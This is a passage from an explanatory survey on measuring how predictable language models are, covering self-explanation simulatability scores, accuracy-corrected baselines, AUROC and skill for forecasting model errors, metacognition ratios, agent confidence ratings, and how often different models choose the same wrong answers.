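Hase and colleagues also subtracted the predictor's score without the explanation from its score with it. If a predictor does well by solving the task, its ability counts in both scores and largely cancels out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build on this with a measure they call Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

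NSG = (rate with explanation − rate without explanation) / (1 − rate without explanation)

The denominator is the largest improvement that was still possible. An NSG of 0.35 means that the explanations reduced the predictor's misses by 35%, counting any new ones they caused. The formula has the same form as the gain over the key, but it uses the predictor's score without the explanation as its baseline and doesn't include the model's accuracy.

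Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models released in 2025. Each model received a short description of a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. The predictor saw the case and the answer, then predicted the model's answer to a second case that usually differed in one or two features. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The second cases came from real data, because artificial edits can produce impossible patients. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results of five predictors.

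The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family, and also Gemma 3 4B, which had the highest gain. Gains are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Model | Rate without explanation | Rate with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
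| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

Explanations helped predictors for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalization. Normalization can change how two models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slightly smaller gain than Claude Haiku 4.5 but a higher NSG, because predictors already predicted it better without explanations.

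NSG showed no consistent trend with model size. It rose with each step up in size across the six Qwen models, and the smallest Gemma model scored far below the other three. But among the proprietary models, Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 33.8%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models produce poor self-explanations and that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of capability.

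NSG also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about five points from explanations, and the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12. Normalizing doesn't remove this difference. NSG calculated from the published averages is about 23% to 24% for the stronger predictors and 33% to 36% for the weaker ones. Scores from studies with different predictors are therefore not comparable, even if the studies used the same formula.

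### What the subtraction leaves in

NSG corrects for how well the predictor does without the explanation, but not for the model's accuracy on the task. An explanation can raise the score by teaching the predictor to solve the task. Suppose explanations from two models contain the same good medical advice. After reading it, a predictor predicts 85% of each model's correct answers, up from 75%, and 20% of its wrong answers, down from 30%.

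For a model with 90% accuracy, the prediction rate rises from 0.705 to 0.785, an NSG of 27%. For a model with 60% accuracy, it rises from 0.57 to 0.59, an NSG of 5%. The explanations have the same effect on c and w for both models, and they make both models' errors harder to predict. The more accurate model gets a much higher score only because more of its answers are correct. Calculating the gain separately for correct and wrong answers would reveal this.

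An experiment by Mayne and colleagues helps show how much of the gain is specific to a model. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 NSG points higher in all five families. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks.

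The replacements still kept most of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the five families, the replacements scored 88% to 95% as high as the originals. Some of the remaining benefit may come from ways of reasoning that the models share, and some from information that makes the task easier. Either way, a high NSG is weak evidence that a predictor has learned something specific to one model.

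Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, the predictors predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. An explanation can help here just by making the predictor less likely to predict a change.

An NSG of 1 is also usually unattainable, because a model's answers vary between samples. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score for two models by sampling their answers repeatedly. A predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so random variation explains less than half of the shortfall.

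### Repeating the model's first answer

A predictor that sees one of the model's answers can take another shortcut and predict that the model will give the same answer again. Its score then equals the share of second questions on which the model's answer stays the same. Hase and Bansal guarded against this when participants predicted the network's output for an edited input. They chose the edits so that half of them changed the output, which meant that repeating the original output scored 0.5.

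*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) measured how often predictors repeat the first answer. It used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, each with several kinds of follow-up question. The models studied were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weaker predictor and GPT-4.1 the stronger.

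Explanations generally made echoing less common, especially when the model's first answer had been wrong. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations and language models wrote the follow-up questions, echoing fell by 20 to 30 points after a wrong first answer. Across all first answers, the change ranged from −10 to +1 points. With other kinds of follow-up question, echoing fell less after a wrong first answer, mostly by under 10 points.

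The one clear exception was follow-ups that added a condition meant to reverse the correct answer, such as asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea level were 4,000 metres higher. On these, explanations reduced echoing by 7 to 24 points overall but changed it by about 2 points or less when the first answer had been wrong.

Hong and Roth treat echoing a wrong answer as clearly undesirable. But the predictor is supposed to predict the model's next answer, and a model that is wrong about a fact may well be wrong again on a related question. A predictor that stops echoing may have become better at predicting the model, or it may have detected the error and gone back to giving the correct answer. The echo rate alone can't distinguish these cases. That would require splitting the follow-up predictions by whether the model answered the follow-up question correctly.

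The overall gains in this study also need careful interpretation, because the predictors could say they couldn't guess, and this counted as a miss. Explanations raised the average prediction rate by about 30 points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger one. In one typical condition, the weaker predictor's rate rose from 0.48 to 0.81, but its rate on the questions it answered rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, so most of the improvement came from answering more questions.

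Hong and Roth required their 28 human participants to guess every time. Participants guessed correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

### Questions without an answer key

Some questions have no correct answer, so researchers have no accuracy to correct for or errors to sample. One of the seven datasets Mayne and colleagues used consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. A predictor can't solve these, but it can still take a shortcut by giving its own opinion or naming whatever the model usually chooses.

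The answer-key baseline is replaced here by the most common answer. Let m be the share of questions on which the model gives its most common answer. A predictor that always names this answer has a prediction rate of m, and the corrected score is

gain over the most common answer = (prediction rate − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose a model keeps the car on course in 700 of 1,000 dilemmas and swerves in 300. A predictor that correctly predicts 680 of the 700 and 80 of the 300 has a prediction rate of 0.76. Always predicting "on course" gives 0.70, so the gain is only 0.20 (0.06 of a possible 0.30). The predictor caught just 27% of the swerves. These departures from the model's usual answer play the role that errors play in tasks with correct answers. Researchers can balance the test in a similar way, by using equal numbers of questions for each answer the model gave.

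This baseline is also worth reporting when there is an answer key. Qwen 3 0.6B almost always chose the same class within a dataset, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted its answers well. It had the lowest NSG of all 18 models when the predictor had already seen one of its answers. In a separate test on the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues compared the full information with a baseline in which the predictor saw only the new question. In that test, Qwen 3 0.6B showed the largest gain in its family, because its behaviour was so unlike what the predictors expected.

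Explanations were least useful on the dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0% compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. They made predictions worse for some models, including Gemma 3 12B, which had an NSG of −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved into the men. All five predictors had relied on the explanation and wrongly predicted that it would not swerve.

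For repeated tests of opinion or behaviour, a stricter baseline is the answer that most other models give to each question. Comparing a predictor with this baseline tests whether it captures anything specific to the model being predicted, whereas comparing it with that model's own most common answer tests whether it captures more than the model's general habit. Researchers should work out the model's usual answer from a separate set of questions, because otherwise the baseline uses information about the test that no real predictor could have.

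## Can anyone foresee when a model will be wrong, once accuracy is allowed for?

Yes-or-no forecasts of whether a model will be right can look good simply because the model is accurate. If a model is right on 95% of questions, a forecaster who always predicts "right" is correct 95% of the time without identifying any errors.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a forecaster's score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A forecaster who gives every question the same score produces only ties, so their AUROC is 0.5, the chance level, whatever the model's accuracy.

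Forecasts made before the model answers use only the question, and they can be used to avoid giving the model a hard one. Forecasts made afterwards can also use the answer, the probabilities behind it or a record of the model's work, but they can only help the user decide whether to check the result. Because they use more evidence, a good score for forecasts made afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the error.

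### Skill relative to the base rate

Many forecasters state a probability that the model will be right instead of a plain yes or no. A common measure of their error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecaster who knows only the model's accuracy, a, and states it for every question scores a × (1 − a). That is 0.24 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.0475 for one with 95%, so the error is about five times lower for the stronger model even though the forecaster can't tell which questions either model will get wrong.

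Skill measures the improvement on this constant forecast:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (a × (1 − a))

Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.18 on the 60% model and another has 0.045 on the 95% model. The first forecaster has more skill, even though the second's score is four times lower. Always stating the model's accuracy would score 0.24 on the 60% model and 0.0475 on the 95% model. The first forecaster's score is 25% below that baseline, a skill of 0.25, while the second's is only about 5% below, a skill of about 0.05. Pacchiardi and colleagues include a similar correction in PredictaBoard, using a score that Winkler published in 1994. Winkler's score is also 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who always states the model's accuracy, and negative for anyone who does worse than that.

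### What AUROC removes and what it leaves in

Skill measures how much a forecast improves on knowing only the accuracy, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models have the same confidence signal, which reads "high" on 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. For each model, the forecaster converts each reading into the correct probability that the answer is right.

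| | Model with 60% accuracy | Model with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the constant forecast | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| Brier score using the signal | 0.156 | 0.043 |
| Skill | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of answers with a "low" reading | 44% | 23% |
| Share of those answers that are wrong | 73% | 17% |

The signal separates right answers from wrong ones equally well for both models, but only AUROC shows this. Skill falls for the stronger model because its errors are rare, so most "low" readings are false alarms. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC for comparing forecasters of models with different accuracies. Users still need the last two rows, because checking a "low" answer finds an error almost three times in four with the weaker model but only about one time in six with the stronger one.

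AUROC removes the effect of the base rate, but it still depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. A forecaster who knows the model's exact chance of success on every question gets an AUROC of only 0.5 if that chance is always 0.80, because there is no difference between questions to rank them by. If the chance is 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.65 on the other half, accuracy is still 80%, but the same forecaster gets 0.73. A benchmark that mixes school arithmetic with research mathematics can therefore give a high AUROC to anyone who can tell which questions are hard, even if they know nothing about the model.

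Ordinary users see a model's confidence in its wording, which is a weak signal of whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (May 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing, and counted unprompted hedges such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gave an AUROC of only 0.56. When they guessed wrongly because of the missing detail, they hedged about as often as when they got a complete question wrong.

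### Dividing confidence by ability

AUROC can also rise simply because a model is better at the task. Psychologists explain this with signal detection theory, which describes how someone chooses between two alternatives using noisy evidence. Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The evidence from positive sentences follows a bell curve around one average, and the evidence from negative sentences follows a bell curve around another. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime") and measures ability at the task. The further a piece of evidence is from the midpoint between the averages, the more confidence it justifies.

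An ideal observer uses all of this evidence both to answer and to rate its confidence. With equally common alternatives and no preference for either, its results are as follows:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their evidence perfectly, so the differences in AUROC come entirely from ability. To correct for ability, psychologists calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the observed ones. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.2, the M-ratio is 0.6, which means the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with 60% of the actual d′. A ratio of 1 matches an ideal observer, and a higher one is possible if more evidence arrives between the answer and the rating. The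 survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) also lists the difference between meta-d′ and d′ as a measure, along with alternatives based on information theory.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the ratio to three models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and they rated their confidence after each answer. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others.

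Every M-ratio was below 1. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice DeepSeek's or Mistral's, but the test did not show that its lead in M-ratio was large enough to matter in practice. On the positive-or-negative task, the three models had similar d′, but DeepSeek's M-ratio was 0.16 below GPT-5's and 0.20 below Mistral's. A model can therefore be much better at a task without making much better use of its evidence when it rates its confidence, and equally able models can differ in how well they use theirs.

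These conclusions depend on the theory's assumptions that the task offers two alternatives, that the evidence follows bell curves (with equal spread in the standard version), and that the confidence ratings draw on the same evidence as the answers. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge that recent work has challenged the long-held view that the ratio is independent of ability and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. If the ratio does vary with ability, a difference in ratio between two models with similar d′ is better evidence than one between a strong model and a weak one.

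Most questions people ask language models don't have two alternatives. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that the ratio is not well defined for open questions such as "Who wrote this novel?" If an analyst treats "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio stays close to 1 however good or bad the confidence signal is. An earlier version of the paper used the ratio this way.

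### How a grading error produced a trend

Cacioli's replacement measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It is 0 if confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Dividing by the total uncertainty is meant to adjust for the base rate, but the measure still depends on accuracy. The signal in the table above separates right from wrong answers equally well for both models, yet it removes 28% of the uncertainty for the model with 60% accuracy and 20% for the model with 95% accuracy.

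The study used four small open-weight models from 2024. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. The models answered each question at seven temperature settings, producing 224,000 answers in total. Confidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, so it measured how readily the model produced the text.

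The second version of the paper reported that, on TriviaQA, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. This seemed to suggest that better models are worse at signalling their errors. A plausible explanation was that the errors that remain in a good model are near misses and so harder to detect.

Then Cacioli found a fault in the program that graded the answers. It accepted exact or near matches to a listed answer, but often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Checked against 1,200 human judgements, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models wrote longer answers than others. The third version, from July 2026, also accepts an answer that contains a listed one.

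| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Uncertainty removed before | Uncertainty removed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Before the correction, Mistral appeared to be the least accurate model and to have the most informative confidence. Afterward, it ranked third of four on informativeness. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, since a random ordering gives a value at least that negative one time in six. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim of an inverse relation. The new grades aren't final, because a further check found that 18.4% of the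 answers the corrected program still rejected were right, and this rate also varied between models.

Under both sets of grades, Gemma's confidence was the least informative on TriviaQA, and confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Gemma's confidence removed 8% of the uncertainty on science and technology questions and 28% on popular culture questions, a wider range than across the four models overall.

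Cacioli also measured how much accuracy rose when the models answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. It rose by 26.3 points for Llama-3-Base, 24.4 for Llama-3-Instruct and 17.4 for Gemma. These gains depend on accuracy too, because Gemma is already right 62.7% of the time and can gain at most 37.3 points. As a share of the possible gain, the rise was 59% for Llama-3-Instruct, 55% for Llama-3-Base and 47% for Gemma. The raw gains therefore exaggerate Gemma's disadvantage, but Gemma still gains the least once accuracy is allowed for.

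### Agents that rate their own work

More recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customers' requests and changes bookings in a database. After finishing each task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. These ratings are therefore late forecasts, made with the whole record of the work available.

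Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, also improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. The ability to tell successes from failures, which the researchers measured with AUROC, generally improved in recent models on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed roughly flat and fell in some of the newest models.

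These two results are compatible. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish failures from successes. On GAIA, recent models became better at judging how often they succeed overall, but not at judging which tasks they had failed. Even on τ-bench, where they did become better at judging which tasks they had failed, they started from a low level. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models, discarding the least confident results raised accuracy among the rest no more than discarding results at random would. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did modestly better.

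The τ-bench results come from just 26 airline tasks, so a few failures can shift them. The benchmark had 50, but earlier checks had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks improved the predictability scores of almost all agents, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Grading mistakes had also looked like mistakes in confidence in Cacioli's study.

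The paper's headline predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, with no correction for the base rate. An agent that reports its average success rate on every task would score 0.76 with 60% accuracy and 0.95 with 95% accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence would get a score equal to its accuracy. The score can therefore rise as agents get better at their tasks, even if their confidence becomes no more informative about individual results. The separate AUROC figures are better evidence, although they also depend on ability and the mix of tasks.

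### Consistency limits what anyone can foresee

If an agent passes and fails the same task at random, nobody can predict from the task alone how the next run will end, so inconsistency limits forecasts made before a run. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. They say the score is normalised by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, which would separate consistency from capability. But the formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible across all accuracies, so it does not separate the two.

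An agent with a 0.95 chance of success on every task would score 0.81, while one with a 0.60 chance on every task would score 0.04. The scores differ even though neither agent is more likely to fail some tasks than others, which means a forecaster could do no better than state the average for each. With only five runs per task, chance variation in the measured success rates would raise the expected scores to about 0.85 and 0.23, which are still far apart.

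Very low accuracy also raises the score. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time can't score below 0.64, because it fails so regularly. This may partly explain why small models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

The dependence on accuracy disappears if the formula divides by the variance at the agent's own accuracy:

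corrected consistency = 1 − (average of p × (1 − p)) / (a × (1 − a))

This formula gives 0 for both agents above and 1 for any agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the others. Its value is also the highest skill that a forecaster can expect from the task alone. Even someone who knows p exactly has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p) on that task, and the formula compares the average of this error with that of the constant forecast. If two agents both have a published consistency score of 0.80, the highest expected skill is 0.79 for one with 60% accuracy and 0.44 for one with 90% accuracy. The more accurate agent's failures are harder to foresee in this case because a larger share of them is due to chance.

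### Programs trained to forecast success

Another approach is to train a separate program on a model's past successes and failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such a program an assessor. For comparison, they cite a 2024 test in which people did only slightly better than guessing when they predicted whether GPT-4 would succeed. The PredictaBoard benchmark provides question-by-question results for 41 models on MMLU-Pro. Assessors are trained on some of these questions and tested on others. The benchmark also includes results for 38 of the models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, to check whether assessors still work on unfamiliar material.

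PredictaBoard doesn't give assessors the model's answers, but they may use the model's internal activity as it processes the question. Similarly, the forecaster in *IntroLM* (2026) learns to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability that the output will meet a standard such as correctness.

The main PredictaBoard measure is the share of questions that the assessor can accept while keeping the model's error rate among them below a set limit, such as 10%. This is useful to someone deciding how much work to hand over, but it deliberately combines the assessor's quality with the model's accuracy. For example, the confidence signal in the earlier table has an AUROC of 0.80 for both models. With a 10% limit, the 95%-accurate model could answer every question even without an assessor, while the 60%-accurate model could answer none, because it is wrong on 14% of even the questions where the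 signal is "high". PredictaBoard therefore also reports AUROC and Winkler's score for the assessor.

Training can also improve a model's forecasts of its own success, but the model may not learn what the trainers intended. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten fairly small open-weight models to estimate their chance of being right before answering multiple-choice questions. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training. Before training, the models stated their estimates in words, and the correlation between these estimates and the probability the models gave to the correct option was 0.04. After training, the researchers read the estimates from the models' internal activity, and the correlation was 0.73.

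However, the trained estimates did not always follow correctness. Yax and colleagues also compared them with how strongly the model concentrated its probability on one option, correct or not, which measures how likely the model is to repeat its answer. On medical questions, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more with this concentration (0.94) than with correctness (0.81). On arithmetic, they correlated more with correctness (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

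The difference seems to depend on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The arithmetic topics were very similar to one another, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology differs considerably from the rest of medicine. After training on arithmetic, the models' estimates followed correctness on other arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine they followed concentration, or how settled the model's answer was. Estimates tended to be closer to the true chance of success when the question was closer to the training material. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned how often they were right on familiar kinds of questions, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar questions, the models relied on how settled their answer was.

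That fallback is informative when a model's confident answers are usually right. It fails when the model is confident in a wrong answer, so confidence measures of this kind miss self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives every time. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never estimated its chance of success at less than 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. On many of those questions its real chance was close to zero, and its estimates were often high.

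## Can anyone foresee which wrong answer a model will give?

Suppose a forecaster knows the correct answer to a question and knows that a model will get it wrong. The forecaster then only has to name the model's wrong answer. With k options, a random guess among the wrong ones succeeds with probability 1/(k − 1), which is a third for four options and a ninth for ten. The prediction rate on errors, w, in the earlier examples measured a harder task, because the predictor was not told when the model would err.

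The uncertainty about a model's answer has two parts. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a is the probability that the model is right,

uncertainty about the answer = uncertainty about right or wrong + (1 − a) × uncertainty about which wrong answer

If three wrong options are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one the model will choose when it errs is 1.58 bits. The total uncertainty about its answer is the uncertainty about whether it will be right, plus 1.58 bits multiplied by its error rate. This comes to 0.97 + 0.63 = 1.60 bits for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.47 + 0.16 = 0.63 bits for one with 90% accuracy. Someone who could foresee every error of the 90% model, but not which wrong option it would choose, would remove three quarters of the uncertainty. A score for the whole answer, like the plain prediction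 rate, is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone can name an accurate model's wrong answers.

### Asking other models

One way to predict a model's wrong answer is to put the question to many other models, discard the correct answers and pick the most common of the rest. This requires no information about the model under study.

Suppose 70% of the other models' wrong answers to a question fall on one option, 20% on another and 10% on the last. If the model under study errs like the others, the predictor is right 70% of the time by guessing the most common wrong answer. Two models drawn at random from those that err pick the same wrong option less often, with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, because either of them may pick a less common one.

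The largest studies report how often pairs of models agree, which lets us bound how often a predictor who always names the most popular wrong answer would be right. The chance that a random pair agrees is the sum of the squares of the wrong answers' popularities. That sum can never exceed the largest popularity, so on the same errors the predictor does at least as well as a random pair. If pairs agree on 60% of their shared errors and there are three wrong options, the predictor should be right between 60% and about 76% of the time. The low figure applies if the models are unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the others, and the high figure applies if every question has an equally strong favourite and the other two wrong options share the rest equally.

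### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. The 71 models mentioned earlier came from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. A larger set of 349 came from a leaderboard of openly available models run by the company Hugging Face. More than 80% of the questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard had ten options, though some had as few as three. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree 12.7% of the time.

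| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both err | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Agreement by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Excess as a share of the room above chance | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Pairs that agree more than chance | 100% | 97.5% |
| Implied hit rate of the most popular wrong answer | 0.42 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.76 |

The fifth and last rows are calculations from the published averages. They show that much of the difference in raw agreement between the two leaderboards comes from the number of answer options. The hit rates are approximate, because agreement between pairs of models gives extra weight to questions that many models get wrong.

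Some of the agreement comes from models that are nearly identical. Kim and colleagues started with the 500 most accurate of 2,041 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They kept those from major developers and up to five from each individual who had adapted someone else's model, so the final list included many variants of a few originals, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. On Helm, two Llama models, one based on the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87% of their shared errors, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. On the questions both models got wrong, anyone with text-unicorn's answers could have predicted nearly all of palmyra-x-v3's.

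The same researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared these ratings with human ones for 450 pairs of résumé and job. The deviations from the human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. Errors in the human ratings may explain part of this correlation, since a human rating that is too low makes every model's rating of the same résumé look too high.

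### Whether accurate models share more wrong answers

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how agreement on errors depends on the two models' accuracies. The table applies their published coefficients to pairs of models from different companies. The Hugging Face pairs also have different architectures and are average on the other measured features. "High" and "low" accuracy mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

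| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| One high, one low | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both high | 0.45 | 0.74 |

On Helm the agreement rises steeply with accuracy, by 22 points from the weak pair to the strong one. On Hugging Face it rises by only five or six points, nearly all of them in the upper half of the range. (A standard deviation need not be the same number of percentage points on both leaderboards.)

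The result on Hugging Face also depends on which questions are included. Kim and colleagues repeated the regression on all questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. If only one of them is wrong, they must disagree, so this version lowers agreement for pairs with different accuracies. On Helm, agreement still rose from 0.23 for two weak models to 0.32 for two strong ones. On Hugging Face, it was 0.26 for two weak models and for two strong ones, and 0.22 for a mixed pair, so agreement was associated with similar accuracy but not with high accuracy.

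Goel and colleagues used a different measure, CAPA, and found that it also rose with accuracy. They compared 130 models, all official releases listed on the Hugging Face leaderboard, using 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro and 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into accuracy bands and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same band. This average had a strong positive correlation with accuracy on both benchmarks. It rose with accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject and in most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where estimates are noisier because no task has more than 250 questions.

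Goel and colleagues also found the trend when they used only the models' final answers and when they measured error consistency, so it doesn't depend on the models' probabilities. They didn't find it with Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the two models' probabilities directly and doesn't correct for accuracy. CAPA also counts correct answers that two models share, so a higher value doesn't prove that they choose the same wrong options more often. Kim and colleagues did measure how often models choose the same wrong options, but the two studies aren't fully independent because both used models from the same leaderboard.

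CAPA could be very small for individual pairs of models. Goel and colleagues compared mid-sized models of similar accuracy from Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Before the models were trained further to follow instructions, Falcon's standard model scored 0.04 with Llama and 0.02 with Mistral. Afterwards, it scored 0.17 and 0.16. The trend with accuracy was also steeper among instruction-trained models. The researchers suggest that developers used similar instruction data, but these models' overconfidence, mentioned earlier, may also contribute.

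These results are old for this field, since the newest Claude model in Kim and colleagues' Helm data dates from October 2024. Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test on newer models. In the main study, 53 graduate students repeatedly sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. An additional check used Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

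Ding reports that GPT models chose the same wrong answers as Claude Haiku and Sonnet more often than expected by chance, but does not report this for Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models. This doesn't fit a simple continuation of the earlier trend, but the evidence is weak because the check was exploratory and GPT-4.1 is an older model. A fairer test would pair Opus 4.7 with a similarly accurate model from another company.

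### Common origins and tempting options

Two models may choose the same wrong answer because they have a common origin. In the Hugging Face regression, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. Architecture itself may matter less than the second figure suggests, because models with the same architecture often share training data or an ancestor too. Goel and colleagues tested this with a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. Before instruction training, its CAPA was 0.06 with Falcon's transformer model but only 0.02 with Llama and 0.01 with Mistral. The greater similarity between the two Falcon models, despite their different designs, suggests that training data and methods matter.

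Models with nothing in common may still choose the same wrong answer if it is especially plausible. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the appeal of each option changes with a model's ability. The study covered 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, and 189 models released between February 2019 and May 2026, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi-K2.6. In one science question, the answer was "the Sun", but a model with partial knowledge might choose "Saturn", a plausible wrong option.

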